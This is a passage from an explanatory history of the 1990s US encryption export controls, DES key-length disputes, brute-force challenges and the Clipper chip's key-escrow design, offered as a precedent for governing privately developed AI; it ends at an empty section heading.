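# The 1990s US encryption controls and the Clipper chip as a precedent for governing privately developed AI

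## Encryption, intelligence gathering and the move of cryptography into private hands

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century governments were almost its only serious users, and in the United States the National Security Agency (NSA) knew far more about it than anyone else. In the 1970s university researchers and computer firms began to design strong encryption of their own. The US government tried to regain control in the 1990s, in a dispute known as the Crypto Wars. It kept encryption products on the State Department's munitions list, which meant that exporting them required a licence, and it promoted the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption device for which the government would hold a copy of every key. By 2000 it had given up most of these controls.

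AI policy researchers study this episode because a state was trying to control powerful software that firms and academics, rather than its own laboratories, were producing. *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (Leung, 2019) uses cryptography, aerospace and biotechnology as cases to predict how governments, firms and researchers will contend over AI.

### Keys and brute-force search

An encryption algorithm is a fixed set of steps that combines a readable message with a key, which is a string of binary digits (bits), to produce unreadable text. Anyone who has the key can reverse the steps. Designers assume that an opponent knows the algorithm, since anyone can take a device apart or read a published standard, so secrecy must depend on the key alone. An opponent without the key can look for a mathematical weakness that gives a shortcut or, failing that, try every possible key until one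 works, which is called brute-force search. Brute-force search eventually succeeds against the systems in common use, so designers try to make it take too long to be practical.

Key length, the number of bits in the key, decides how far out that is. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, so eight more bits multiply the work by 256. Smid and Branstad (1988), in *The Data Encryption Standard*, describe a letter of October 1975 in which Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, put a price on such a search. Hellman imagined a machine of one million chips, each trying a million keys a second, and thought it would cost about $20 million. At that speed the arithmetic runs as follows. (On average the right key turns up halfway through.)

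| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | about 1 second |
| 48 bits | 281 trillion | under 5 minutes |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 20 hours |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 7 months |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10¹⁹ years |

Forty bits was the typical length in the "export-grade" encryption of the 1990s, which firms deliberately weakened so that they could sell it abroad.

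Until the mid-1970s, both parties in every such system needed the same key, which somebody had to deliver by a safe route before they could talk. Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, pointed out that a network of n users contains (n² − n)/2 pairs, or roughly half a million for a thousand users. A firm cannot wait for a courier before its first conversation with each new customer. Diffie and Hellman's remedy was public-key encryption, in which each user has two linked keys. The user lists the public key in a directory, and anyone can use it to scramble a message, but only the private key, which the user never shares, can unscramble it. As long as nobody can feasibly compute the private key from the public one, two strangers can exchange secrets without prior arrangement.

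### Who wanted weak encryption and who wanted it strong

The NSA has two conflicting missions. It collects information from foreign communications (signals intelligence) and protects American communications from foreign interception (communications security).

Foreign use of strong encryption directly damages the first mission. In the summer of 1951, North Korea changed all its codes to a type nobody could break. According to the National Security Archive's *National Security Agency Releases History of Cold War Intelligence Activities* (2008), American codebreakers then had to rely on low-level voice intercepts and patterns in the enemy's traffic for the last two years of the Korean War. A cheap commercial product sold worldwide could do the same damage in many countries at once. The second mission gave the agency a reason to want strong encryption at home, particularly after it found in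 the 1970s that the Soviet Union was collecting information on a large scale from the telephone calls of the US government and its defence contractors.

The FBI worried that encryption would defeat wiretaps. Even with a judge's authorisation, an intercepted call is useless if investigators cannot decipher it. Louis Freeh, then the bureau's director, told a Senate committee in 1997 that unbreakable encryption would "devastate our ability to fight crime". Leung notes that law enforcement also gains from encryption, which prevents theft of information and secures police communications, but the FBI judged the losses greater. Neither agency wanted to abolish encryption, but both wanted to be able to read encrypted messages, either because the encryption was weak enough to break or because someone had kept a spare key.

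Banks needed strong encryption to prevent theft, as Coppersmith (1994) illustrates with a cash machine in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. The machine checks with a central computer that the customer has the money, and the computer sends back a message authorising payment. A thief who taps an unprotected line can record that message and replay it until the machine is empty. Larger sums also moved by electronic message, and by 1988, Smid and Branstad report, American banks were transferring more than $400 billion a day among themselves and their customers. Software and computer firms wanted to sell banks a product they could trust, preferably the same one in every country.

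For citizens, the issue was privacy. Watergate and the congressional investigations of the intelligence agencies had made many Americans in the 1970s suspicious of government eavesdropping. In *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner quotes Whitfield Diffie, Hellman's co-author, as saying he was "always concerned about individuals, an individual's privacy as opposed to government secrecy".

Encryption is therefore a dual-use technology, meaning that it has both civilian and military or intelligence uses. It is an awkward case because the civilian and military versions can be identical. An algorithm that protects a cash machine will protect an embassy's cables or a smuggler's calls equally well.

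### Out of the agencies

Until the 1970s, American cryptography, the study and practice of encryption, was largely the NSA's domain. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) mentions a small market in unclassified commercial equipment, but the most advanced techniques were classified, and soldiers, diplomats and spies used them.

IBM began working on cryptography in the late 1960s, when its researcher Horst Feistel developed a family of encryption systems called Lucifer. Lucifer had no obvious buyer at first. In 1971 Lloyds Bank of London asked IBM how to secure a cash-dispensing terminal, and IBM set up a group under Walter Tuchman to turn Lucifer into a product for banks.

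University researchers followed with more radical ideas. Diffie and Hellman ended their 1976 paper by saying they hoped to draw others into a subject that "a nearly total government monopoly" had discouraged people from entering. They had a practical way for two strangers to agree on a key in public, but not a complete public-key encryption system, which they said was still a largely open problem. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found one in 1977. Their method, RSA, relies on the fact that multiplying two very large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is extremely hard.

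Government cryptographers had discovered public-key encryption first. James Ellis, who worked for the British government, had the idea in 1970, and his colleague Clifford Cocks devised a variant of RSA in 1973, but their employer kept the work secret. According to the NSA's declassified internal history from 1998, the agency still regarded the technique as secret when RSA appeared. It had reviewed Rivest's application for federal research money and returned it without comment because the wording was too general to be alarming. Classification gave the state a lead of only a few years because it could bind the government's own mathematicians but not outsiders who discovered the same mathematics independently. *Keeping Secrets* (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014) reports that some officials thought publishing the Stanford work was tantamount to treason. The NSA tried to restrain such research, with little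 success.

### The Data Encryption Standard

Meanwhile, the government itself was making an encryption algorithm public. In 1972 the National Bureau of Standards, a part of the Commerce Department that later became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began work on protecting computer data. It wanted a single published algorithm that both federal agencies and businesses could use for unclassified information. Little expertise existed outside the secret agencies, and a call for candidates in May 1973 produced nothing acceptable. After a second call in August 1974, IBM submitted an algorithm descended from Lucifer, which the bureau asked the NSA to evaluate.

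People argued for decades over what the NSA did next. According to the NSA's own history, its staff disagreed about whether to take part. A competent public standard might spread to Third World governments, drug traffickers and terrorists, but the recent discovery of Soviet eavesdropping was a reason to help. Once the agency had decided to help, it looked for ways to limit the damage. One influential algorithm might drive out its competitors and leave fewer systems to attack. The algorithm might also be made strong enough to withstand everything short of a massive brute-force search, yet still leave an opening for a very sophisticated and expensive attack. The NSA worked with IBM to strengthen the algorithm against shortcuts while trying to persuade the company to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56.

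The table above shows roughly how much those few bits mattered. Diffie and Hellman argued at the time that eight more bits would put a search beyond even the intelligence agencies' budgets, and that eight fewer would bring it within reach of almost any organisation of reasonable size. They thought 56 bits was probably safe against a commercial rival but possibly very vulnerable to an intelligence service.

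Critics also suspected a more serious problem than the short key. IBM would not publish all the reasoning behind the algorithm's eight substitution tables, called S-boxes, and critics feared that the NSA had hidden a "trap door" there, a secret weakness that only it could use. The evidence favours the NSA and IBM. Coppersmith, a member of the design team, explained in 1994 that IBM had known since 1974 of a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis, which tracks how a small difference between two messages carries through the encryption. The team had designed the tables to resist it. Publishing the design rules would have revealed the method, so IBM kept them secret after discussions with the NSA. Coppersmith was defending his own work, but later outside research supports his account. When Eli Biham and Adi Shamir worked out the attack independently around 1990, they needed the target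 machine to encrypt about 10¹⁴ messages of the attacker's choosing, which made the attack impractical.

The critics had the stronger case on key length. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) found no tampering and concluded that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient", with IBM making the decisions. An NSA evaluator went further in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011), saying the aim had been to make the algorithm as strong as possible because American banks and the government would rely on it. That is believable of the S-boxes but hard to reconcile with the agency's request for 48 bits. The internal history deserves more weight on this point than a public reminiscence, because it was a classified account for insiders and there was no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing detail. Users had their own reasons to accept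 the shorter key. According to Smid and Branstad, they agreed at a workshop that a longer one would have cost little extra, but they thought 56 bits adequate for ten to fifteen years, and there was some fear that any change would make the products impossible to export.

The bureau issued the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in January 1977 without changing the algorithm. At a workshop the previous August, most participants had guessed that a machine to break it would cost $10 million to $12 million and need between six months and ten years for a full search. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built one for about $130,000 that found a key in four and a half days on average. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard* concedes that the critics had been right about the pace of computing. By that time DES was used worldwide and difficult to replace. The NSA had proposed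 a more sophisticated algorithm in 1987, but the banks had invested too much money in DES and asked to be left alone.

The Data Encryption Standard drew more people into cryptography, though some in the NSA had hoped it would keep the field narrow. It gave academics a serious, fully published algorithm to attack, and NIST credits it with starting the non-military study of encryption.

### The state, firms and researchers

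Leung sorts the participants into the state, firms and researchers, and each group was divided. Within the state, the NSA and the FBI usually pressed for control, while the Commerce Department and many members of Congress tended to favour trade and privacy. President Carter formalised part of this split with a directive that left cryptography for national defence with the NSA and made Commerce responsible for protecting other sensitive information, including dealings with the private sector. The NSA and Commerce fought over the boundary for the rest of his term.

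The firms included small specialist vendors of encryption, large technology companies that built it into their products, and the telephone and internet companies that carried the traffic. Researchers were divided mainly between government cryptographers, who worked in secret, and an open community of academics, hobbyists and "cypherpunks" (activists who valued encryption as a defence against surveillance). Diffie, who never held a formal academic post, belonged to both the cypherpunks and the research community.

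### Timeline, 1976 to 2000

The dates for the Clipper chip and for the export changes of 1996 and 1999 come from *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015).

- **November 1976:** Diffie and Hellman publish *New Directions in Cryptography*.
- **January 1977:** The National Bureau of Standards issues DES.
- **1977:** Rivest, Shamir and Adleman devise RSA.
- **1981:** Researchers outside government hold the first Crypto conference.
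- **1993:** The White House introduces the Clipper chip.
- **May 1994:** The computer scientist Matt Blaze discovers a flaw in the Clipper system.
- **1996:** An executive order moves most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's export controls.
- **1998:** The Electronic Frontier Foundation builds a machine that breaks DES by brute force.
- **September 1999:** The White House announces the end of nearly all limits on exporting retail encryption products.
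- **January 2000:** The Commerce Department issues the new export rules.

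## How export licensing restricted encryption products

US law did not prohibit making, selling or using encryption within the country, so the government relied on its power to license exports. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the State Department licensed exports of the items on its munitions list, which it classed as arms. Under the Export Administration Act, the Commerce Department licensed exports of dual-use goods through the Export Administration Regulations. Until the end of 1996, the munitions list covered almost any hardware or software that could keep information confidential, including a word processor that could encrypt a document.

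An exporter had good reason to care which list applied. The National Academies compared the two in 1996:

| | Munitions list (State) | Commerce controls |
|---|---|---|
| What brings an item under control | Broad category; the buyer's purpose is irrelevant | Specific performance figures |
| Approval before each export | Required | Generally not needed |
| Deadline for a decision | None | 120 days |
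| Grounds for refusal | Very general, such as the national interest | Specific, such as likely diversion to a banned country |
| Comparable products from foreign suppliers (foreign availability) | State may ignore them | Commerce must consider them |
| Review by a judge | None | Available |

### One product through the system

In 1994, a mail program that encrypted messages with DES was on the munitions list by default. A software firm that wanted to sell such a program in Germany usually began by formally asking the State Department for a "commodity jurisdiction" ruling, which would transfer the program to Commerce Department controls. Karn, an engineer who tested the system with several requests, published one of them (Karn 1994). It is addressed to the State Department's Office of Defense Trade Controls and the NSA, and it asks for a 15-day expedited review, which was open to mass-market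 software. The State Department issued the ruling, but the NSA judged whether the export would harm national security.

Experienced firms consulted the NSA before applying for an export licence. The agency was willing to discuss a design early and in confidence, and the firm learned what it would have to change. But the NSA would not promise a licence for a product that did not yet exist, so a firm could redesign its program and still be refused a licence.

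If the State Department transferred the program to Commerce, the government's review was over and the firm could sell copies abroad with little further paperwork. A mass-market program with DES had no realistic chance of a transfer. It stayed on the munitions list, and the firm needed a licence that named the product, the foreign customer and the permitted use. The sales contract had to bind the customer to those terms. Diffie and Landau (2005) point out in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that this suited ordinary commerce poorly, because manufacturers often sell through resellers, who may not know the final buyers or may not want to reveal them. If the German customer was a bank or the subsidiary of an American company, the firm would probably get its licence, because officials informally favoured such buyers. For most other customers, it could expect a refusal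 or a negotiation about weakening the product.

A firm that was refused a license often could not find out why, because officials could not lawfully disclose some of the reasons to anyone without a security clearance. The firm then had no way of knowing whether a slightly different product would pass, and no independent body heard appeals. Because encryption was legally a munition, sanctions on arms sales also applied to it, so an export could be held up for reasons unrelated to the product. The National Academies committee heard of an American bank that wanted encryption for its branch in China. The State Department held up the export because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss supplier got the contract.

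National security officials told the committee that they approved nearly all applications, and did so within a few weeks at most. Vendors answered that they did not apply when the NSA had warned them to expect a refusal, and that the official processing times left out the preliminary talks. Both accounts can be true. If they are, the approval rate is a poor measure of how restrictive the system was, because it excludes the products most likely to be refused. Complaints were an equally poor measure, because several companies would speak to the committee only in confidence, for fear of harming their next application.

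Moving encryption to the Commerce Department's list changed less than the table suggests. When President Clinton transferred most commercial encryption to Commerce at the end of 1996, the order exempted it from the usual test of foreign availability. Diffie and Landau note that the staff who handled the licences also moved from the State Department. According to FindLaw's *Piecing Together the Encryption Puzzle*, a broader interagency review gave the NSA and the FBI an effective veto. CCIA, a trade association of computer and communications firms, complained that FBI objections were delaying licences for foreign banks and American subsidiaries, which officials had previously approved routinely. Review times rose from one week to six.

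### The 40-bit rule

The industry won a quicker route for mass-market software by threatening to go to Congress. Representative Mel Levine had introduced a bill to free all commercially available encryption programs. According to Reason's *Code Words* (1992), the NSA then agreed to a compromise. On 17 July 1992, the Bush administration and the Software Publishers Association concluded an agreement under which a program would go to Commerce more or less automatically if it used the RC2 or RC4 algorithm with a key of no more than 40 bits. Both algorithms were trade secrets of RSA Data Security, a California encryption company.

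The State Department attached conditions that blocked the obvious ways around the limit. A program could not run the same data through both algorithms in turn, and it had to prevent users and other programs from altering the encryption or lengthening the key. To check the product, the department sent the firm test data and a random key. The firm encrypted the data and returned the result, and the product qualified if the result matched the known answer. These conditions appeared in a departmental newsletter rather than in the published regulations, so officials could change them without inviting public comment.

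Diffie and Landau compare restricting encryption by key length to sorting guns by calibre. Sorting guns by size makes sense because small arms have civilian uses and artillery does not, but civilian and military encryption can be identical. Officials still had to pick a number. The National Academies committee looked for an analysis behind the 40-bit limit, found none, and concluded that the number was most likely a political compromise.

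Critics immediately said the 40-bit key limit was too low. Garfinkel, in *NSA allows encryption*, reported an estimate that a computer performing 100 million instructions a second could break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in a year. The director of system software at NeXT, a computer maker, calculated from this that a few hundred of the company's workstations could do it in a day. RSA Data Security's president thought the most likely attackers were engineers using their employers' computers at night.

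Even 40-bit encryption made mass interception harder for the NSA. As Diffie and Landau explain, interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to select which messages to record, and it cannot do this if they are unreadable. Hellman's hypothetical million-chip machine would have needed about half a second, on average, to find each 40-bit key, so it could have read about 160,000 messages a day, a tiny share of the world's traffic. Weak encryption in general use could therefore obstruct mass interception while giving little protection to anyone the agency had already singled out.

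### Two versions of the same program

Firms that wanted to offer Americans stronger encryption than they could export had to make two products. Netscape, whose Navigator was then the leading web browser, sold a version with 128-bit encryption in American shops and gave away a 40-bit version over the internet, where foreigners could download it. The weaker version used RC4 with a 128-bit key but sent 88 bits in the clear, which left an eavesdropper only 40 to guess. Strong and weak versions could communicate only at the weaker level, so an American with the 128-bit browser had no more protection than a foreigner when visiting a site that supported only export-grade encryption.

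Many more people in the United States used the 40-bit version of Netscape's browser than the version with stronger encryption because downloading it was much more convenient, according to the National Academies. Tech Monitor reported that Netscape negotiated with the State Department for months before it could offer the stronger version for download to American citizens and residents. Users had to supply a name, postal address, e-mail address and telephone number. In *Re: Netscape download requirements*, Netscape engineer Weinstein (1996) explains to a puzzled user that the department had approved the checking procedure in writing.

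In August 1996, Microsoft announced a free 128-bit version of its browser, Internet Explorer 3.0 (Microsoft, 1996). Its website blocked the download for anyone it could not identify as American or Canadian. According to a Microsoft support note, *Unable to Download 128-Bit Version of Internet Explorer*, people whose office network reached the internet through a shared proxy server might be blocked. The barrier was lower offline. Robichaux (1996), in *Netscape does the right thing*, describes a $49 computer book that came with the 128-bit Navigator on a disc and had a small yellow "NOT FOR EXPORT" tag on the back cover.

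Writing a second, weaker version of a product for export was fairly cheap, but marketing, manufacturing and supporting two versions for years cost much more. Selling two versions also made it clear to foreign customers that they were getting the inferior one. American information technology firms made about half their sales abroad, so many built a single product that would pass export review and sold it everywhere. Microsoft shipped its Windows NT 4 operating system worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace the module with a stronger one, but the National Academies committee expected that many would not bother.

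Lotus tried a third arrangement for Notes, a program that companies used to share documents and messages. The North American edition used 64-bit keys and the international edition used 40-bit keys. By January 1996, according to the news report *Crippled Notes export encryption* (1996), the product's chief developer, Ray Ozzie, was saying that customers had "basically lost confidence in 40-bit cryptography". Lotus negotiated permission to export 64-bit keys on condition that the program encrypted 24 of the bits with an NSA public key and sent them with the message. The agency could recover those 24 bits and would then have to search for only the remaining 40. Anyone else would have to search for all 64, which would take about 17 million times as long. IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996) quotes Ozzie as calling this a "short-term, pragmatic solution"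 and not the right one for the long term.

### Breaking 40-bit and 56-bit keys

The customers' doubts came from simple arithmetic. A computer that tests one million keys a second needs about 13 days to try all 2⁴⁰ keys. A 56-bit key has 16 more bits, which multiplies the work by 65,536, so the same computer would need about 2,300 years. Because the keys can be divided among machines that work independently, a thousand such computers would finish the 40-bit search in under 20 minutes and the 56-bit search in a little over two years.

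In July 1995 Hal Finney, a cypherpunk, challenged others to decrypt a recorded Netscape session, which contained an order form with a made-up name and address and was protected by 40-bit encryption. Damien Doligez of INRIA, a French computing research institute, split the search for the key among about 120 workstations and a few larger parallel computers, and found it after eight days. A second group had found the same key about two hours earlier. Richard Clayton of Cambridge University puts Doligez's average speed at 850,000 keys a second. When Finney posted another challenge, volunteers across the internet solved it in less than 32 hours.

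Netscape responded that breaking a single session took at least $10,000 worth of computing time. That offered little protection to a company with valuable secrets, and the estimate soon looked too high. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a session in eight days with one $83,000 graphics computer, and the computer's manufacturer put the cost at $584. Each company had reason to favor its own estimate, but the manufacturer's is plausible because the search used only eight days of the machine's working life.

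DES was next. From January 1997 RSA Data Security, which wanted the export limits raised, offered prizes for decrypting messages protected by 56-bit DES.

| Date solved | Key length | Equipment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40 bits | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days |
| August 1995 | 40 bits | Volunteers' computers | Under 32 hours |
| January 1996 | 40 bits | One $83,000 graphics computer | 8 days |
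| June 1997 | 56 bits | Tens of thousands of volunteers' computers | Under 5 months |
| February 1998 | 56 bits | Volunteers' computers | Under 6 weeks |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | The Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | 56 bits | The same machine and nearly 100,000 computers | About 22 hours |

The 1997 volunteers were fairly lucky and had to test only about a quarter of the possible keys, which would have taken one computer testing a million keys a second 570 years. Few criminals could recruit tens of thousands of strangers to help, so a defender of the export rules could fairly call the result a stunt. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine was harder to dismiss because a medium-sized company could afford to build one, let alone a foreign government. Its purpose-built chips together tested about 90 billion keys a second. The materials cost about $130,000,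 and the whole project cost less than $250,000.

### How a fixed limit goes out of date

The 40-bit limit was supposed to separate encryption that was safe to export from encryption that was not, but 40-bit keys became easier to break as computing got cheaper. As a rough rule, the cost of a given amount of computing halved every 18 months, which took one bit off the practical strength of every key. By mid-1998, six years after the agreement, a 40-bit key was as cheap to break as a 36-bit key had been at the start. The limit would have had to rise to 44 bits to maintain the original level of protection. Purpose-built chips and borrowed computers made the actual decline steeper. This problem, threshold obsolescence, can affect any rule that uses a fixed technical figure to represent a danger or a degree of safety, if progress changes what the figure means.

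The officials who could have raised the limit had little reason to do so, because cheaper computing made export-grade messages easier for the NSA to read. It also left foreign customers less protected against everyone else. The 1992 agreement let industry representatives meet the agency twice a year to ask for looser rules, but the general limit for mass-market software stayed at 40 bits for more than four years.

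The government raised the limit too late. From the end of 1996, firms could export 56-bit products after a single review, but only if they promised to develop key recovery, a system for giving the government access to keys. Even this concession was due to expire after two years (Federal Register, 1996). In 1998 the administration dropped the condition and allowed 56-bit exports to nearly all destinations (FindLaw, *Summary of Encryption Policy Update*). That same year, the Electronic Frontier Foundation took less than three days to break a message encrypted with a 56-bit key.

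Officials could have judged each product on its merits instead of setting a fixed limit, but they already did that for everything above 40 bits, and firms complained most about the resulting uncertainty. The National Academies committee recognised the trade-off. Under a clear rule, firms know what is allowed, but they will also build products right up to the limit and look for ways around it. Case-by-case judgement can keep up with technology, but it works only if firms trust the regulator, and these firms did not. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, find the same difficulty in international export controls, where governments have to list items in detail and then struggle to keep the lists up to date. Raising the limit by one bit every 18 months would have been both clear and adaptable, but it would have committed the NSA in advance to giving up access.

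### Legal at home, controlled at the border

Anyone in the United States could sell or import encryption of any strength without restriction. But until February 1996, an American who took the same software abroad on a laptop for a business trip needed a temporary export licence, a requirement the Clinton administration had promised two years earlier to end. Controlling exports but not domestic sales made some sense for cipher machines, which are bulky and have to pass through customs. It made less sense for software, because a disc with an encryption program on it looks like any other disc, and a single copy that gets abroad can be duplicated for everyone there.

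The internet made it hard to say what counted as an export. If someone put a program on an American server and a person in France downloaded it, it was unclear which of them had exported it. The National Academies committee could find no official document that answered the question. The closest thing was a letter the State Department had sent to a lawyer in March 1994, which appeared to allow posting if the server admitted only users in the United States and Canada. The letter also appeared to accept a server that changed the name of the program's folder every few minutes and displayed the current name in a public notice limiting the software to American and Canadian use. Anyone abroad could ignore the notice and use the folder name to download the program.

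Export rules could influence what large companies built into products for ordinary users, even though they could not keep strong encryption from a determined foreigner. The National Academies committee thought this influence was closer to the real concern. A few copies of a good program abroad did not threaten American intelligence gathering, but 20 million might. A company hoping to reach that many customers needed the government's permission and could not risk breaking the law. Through such companies, the controls also affected the domestic market, which the law did not restrict. The FBI acknowledged to the committee in 1995 that the controls might well have held back both the spread and the sales of encryption at home.

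## How the Clipper chip and key escrow worked, and why buyers refused them

The export rules gave the government no control over products sold only to Americans. In 1992 AT&T announced one such product, the TSD-3600, which worried the Justice Department. It was a small box that fitted between the handset and base of an ordinary telephone and encrypted the conversation with DES. *Codes, Keys and Conflicts* (Landau, Kent et al., 1994) describes it as the first mass-market voice encryption device from a major corporation. The panel that wrote the report included an NSA official, a federal prosecutor and Whitfield Diffie, and took no position on policy. AT&T would have 10,000 of the devices ready by April 1993, according to *Clipper Encryption* (Sessions, 1993), a secret briefing from the FBI's director to the White House.

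Officials persuaded AT&T to replace DES with an NSA-designed chip, promising in return to buy a large number of the modified devices, and AT&T recalled the DES models. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that the NSA drew up the scheme hurriedly once the government heard about the telephone. The cipher inside the chip was older than the scheme, as NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) refers to an NSA technical report on it from May 1991.

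### The bargain

On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip. It relied on key escrow, in which others hold a copy of the decryption key so that the state can obtain it with legal authority. The public would get much stronger encryption than DES, and the police could still understand the calls they lawfully intercepted. The idea appealed to people who disliked every other option. In an interview for Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel in 1993, recalled Vice President Al Gore saying that key escrow "elegantly addresses the issue".

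Adoption was voluntary, but the government encouraged it. According to the White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993), the president told the attorney general to buy devices containing the chip with money from confiscated assets and to ask manufacturers to install it. In February 1994 NIST adopted the technology as a federal standard, the Escrowed Encryption Standard. Agencies could then specify it when they bought equipment, but they could still choose DES.

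At the same time, the White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) promised procedures for exporting Clipper products to most countries, while the government would keep restricting the most sophisticated encryption of other kinds. In April 1993 officials had offered only to consider export licences case by case, for American companies protecting their own communications abroad. Under the new procedures, a firm that could easily export only software with 40-bit encryption could export telephones with 80-bit encryption, provided the US government held the keys.

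The administration hoped that these inducements would make a law unnecessary. In answers that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) published in 1993, officials reasoned that key escrow might become "the easiest and most available privacy protection", which would make regulating private encryption needlessly drastic. But as Landau and colleagues pointed out, the police would keep their access only if people bought Clipper instead of its competitors.

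### What happened during a Clipper call

When two people with AT&T devices switched to secure mode, the devices used Diffie and Hellman's method to agree on a session key for that call alone. Each device then displayed four characters derived from the exchange. The callers could read these aloud to each other, and a mismatch would mean that someone was intercepting the call and posing as each caller to the other.

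The device passed the session key to its Clipper chip, which prepared a 128-bit package called the Law Enforcement Access Field. According to Blaze, it contained:

- a 32-bit number identifying the chip
- the 80-bit session key, encrypted with a key unique to that chip
- a 16-bit check value, which allowed the receiving chip to test whether the package was valid for this call.

The chip encrypted the whole package with a "family key" that all compatible chips shared, and sent it ahead of the conversation. The chip at the other end did not decrypt anything until it received a package that passed the check. Both chips then encrypted the speech with Skipjack, the NSA's cipher, which scrambled each 64-bit block of data in 32 rounds.

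Three keys were therefore involved, each 80 bits long:

| Key | Who had it | What it decrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Session key | The two telephones, for one call | The conversation |
| Chip key | One chip, with a component at each of two agencies | Every session key that the chip sent |
| Family key | All compatible chips and the government's decoding equipment | The access field |

The key held in escrow was the chip key. Mykotronx, the manufacturer, programmed the chips in a secure room in California while officers from the two escrow agencies watched. Each agency took away one 80-bit component of the key. Comparing the components bit by bit produced the chip key, with a one wherever they differed and a zero wherever they matched. One component alone revealed nothing about the key. Cutting the key in half would have been much less secure, because an agency holding 40 bits would have had to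 guess only the other 40.

### From a wiretap order to readable speech

To listen to a suspect who used a Clipper telephone, the police would take these steps:

1. Investigators obtain legal authority to tap the line, normally a court order, as they would for any wiretap.
2. They find that they cannot understand the call, record it, and send the tape to the FBI.
3. The FBI's decoding machine uses the family key to decrypt the access field and read the chip's identifying number.
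4. The FBI sends that number to the two escrow agencies, NIST and a division of the Treasury Department, with evidence of the legal authority. Each agency returns its component.
5. The machine combines the components into the chip key and uses it to decrypt the session key.
6. The machine uses the session key to turn the recording back into speech.

The chip key from either telephone was enough to decrypt both sides of a call, because both sides used the same session key. NIST wrote the shared session key into the standard after a commenter asked for access to both sides of a conversation. With two different session keys, the police would have needed court orders against both parties to hear more than one side.

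Once the FBI had a chip's key, it could decrypt every call the chip encrypted, past or future, without going back to the escrow agencies. One industry group told NIST that better engineering could prevent this. NIST replied that later chips might include technical limits, but for now it would rely on administrative procedures. An official would have to erase the key from the machine by hand when the court order expired. The Justice Department's rules forbade investigators to keep the key any longer, but Landau and colleagues note that a violation of those rules gave a defendant no grounds to have evidence excluded.

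### The government's case

Officials could fairly claim that Clipper would improve most people's privacy. Almost nobody encrypted telephone calls in 1993, so a Clipper user would gain protection from criminals, business rivals and foreign intelligence services. Skipjack's key was 24 bits longer than that of DES, so a brute-force search would take nearly 17 million times as much work. The police would gain no new legal power to tap telephones.

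Supporters also argued that escrow would make illegal wiretaps easier to detect. A corrupt officer needed only access to the line to tap an ordinary telephone. To listen to a Clipper telephone, the officer would also have to obtain key components from two agencies, and the designers intended the system to leave an electronic record. This argument supports Clipper over no encryption, but ordinary strong encryption would have shut the officer out completely.

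Because the NSA had classified Skipjack's design, the government asked five outside experts to examine it. They included Dorothy Denning, a Georgetown University computer scientist who became Clipper's best-known defender, and Walter Tuchman, who had led the IBM group behind DES. The group calculated in *SKIPJACK Review* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) that one processor of a Cray supercomputer would need more than 400 billion years to try every key. A hypothetical machine with 1.2 billion specialised chips, costing $1.2 billion, might do it in a year. Skipjack's key was 24 bits longer than DES's, so if the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 36 years, until 2029, for the cost of breaking Skipjack to fall to that of breaking DES in 1993.

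The reviewers also looked for mathematical shortcuts. They ran statistical tests on the cipher's output and studied its resistance to differential cryptanalysis, the attack that IBM had kept secret in the 1970s. They found no significant risk. They acknowledged that a full evaluation would take many years, and that they had concentrated on how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher. They met for two three-day periods in June and July and worked individually in between.

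The review was good evidence that Skipjack was strong, but much weaker evidence that Clipper was safe to use, because the reviewers left the assessment of the whole system, including key storage, for a later report. Most objections concerned that wider system.

### Secret design and expensive hardware

Brickell and colleagues concluded that Skipjack would be just as strong if everyone knew how it worked. The government kept it secret because publishing it would have revealed techniques that the NSA used to protect classified information. Publishing it would also have allowed anyone to build a device that worked with Clipper telephones but sent no usable access field.

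That second reason also ruled out software, which users can copy and alter. The cipher had to stay inside a chip that resisted attempts to take it apart and study it. NIST estimated that the existing chip would hold out for one to four years against a specialised laboratory spending $1 million to $4 million. A foreign government or a large company could easily afford that.

Buyers therefore had to trust a cipher that independent researchers could not test, from the agency that critics had long suspected of tampering with DES. Fifteen of the 22 industry organisations that commented on the standard objected to the secret algorithm. After the NSA published Skipjack in June 1998, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues spent a week analysing it. *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts* (1998) presents their main result, a very fast attack on a version with three of the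 cipher's 320 XOR operations removed (XOR is the same bit-by-bit comparison that combined the key components). The attack did not break Skipjack itself, but it gave evidence about the cipher's margin of safety that outsiders could not have obtained in 1993.

Hardware was also expensive. Clipper chips cost about $15 each in batches of 10,000, and industry experts told Landau and colleagues that this would add about $60 to the price of a finished product. Software encryption cost far less to reproduce. Only Mykotronx made the chips, and any other manufacturer would need the NSA's approval. Computer companies disliked depending on a single supplier, and some feared that building in the technology would lead to the NSA influencing the design of their processors.

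### Keys in government hands

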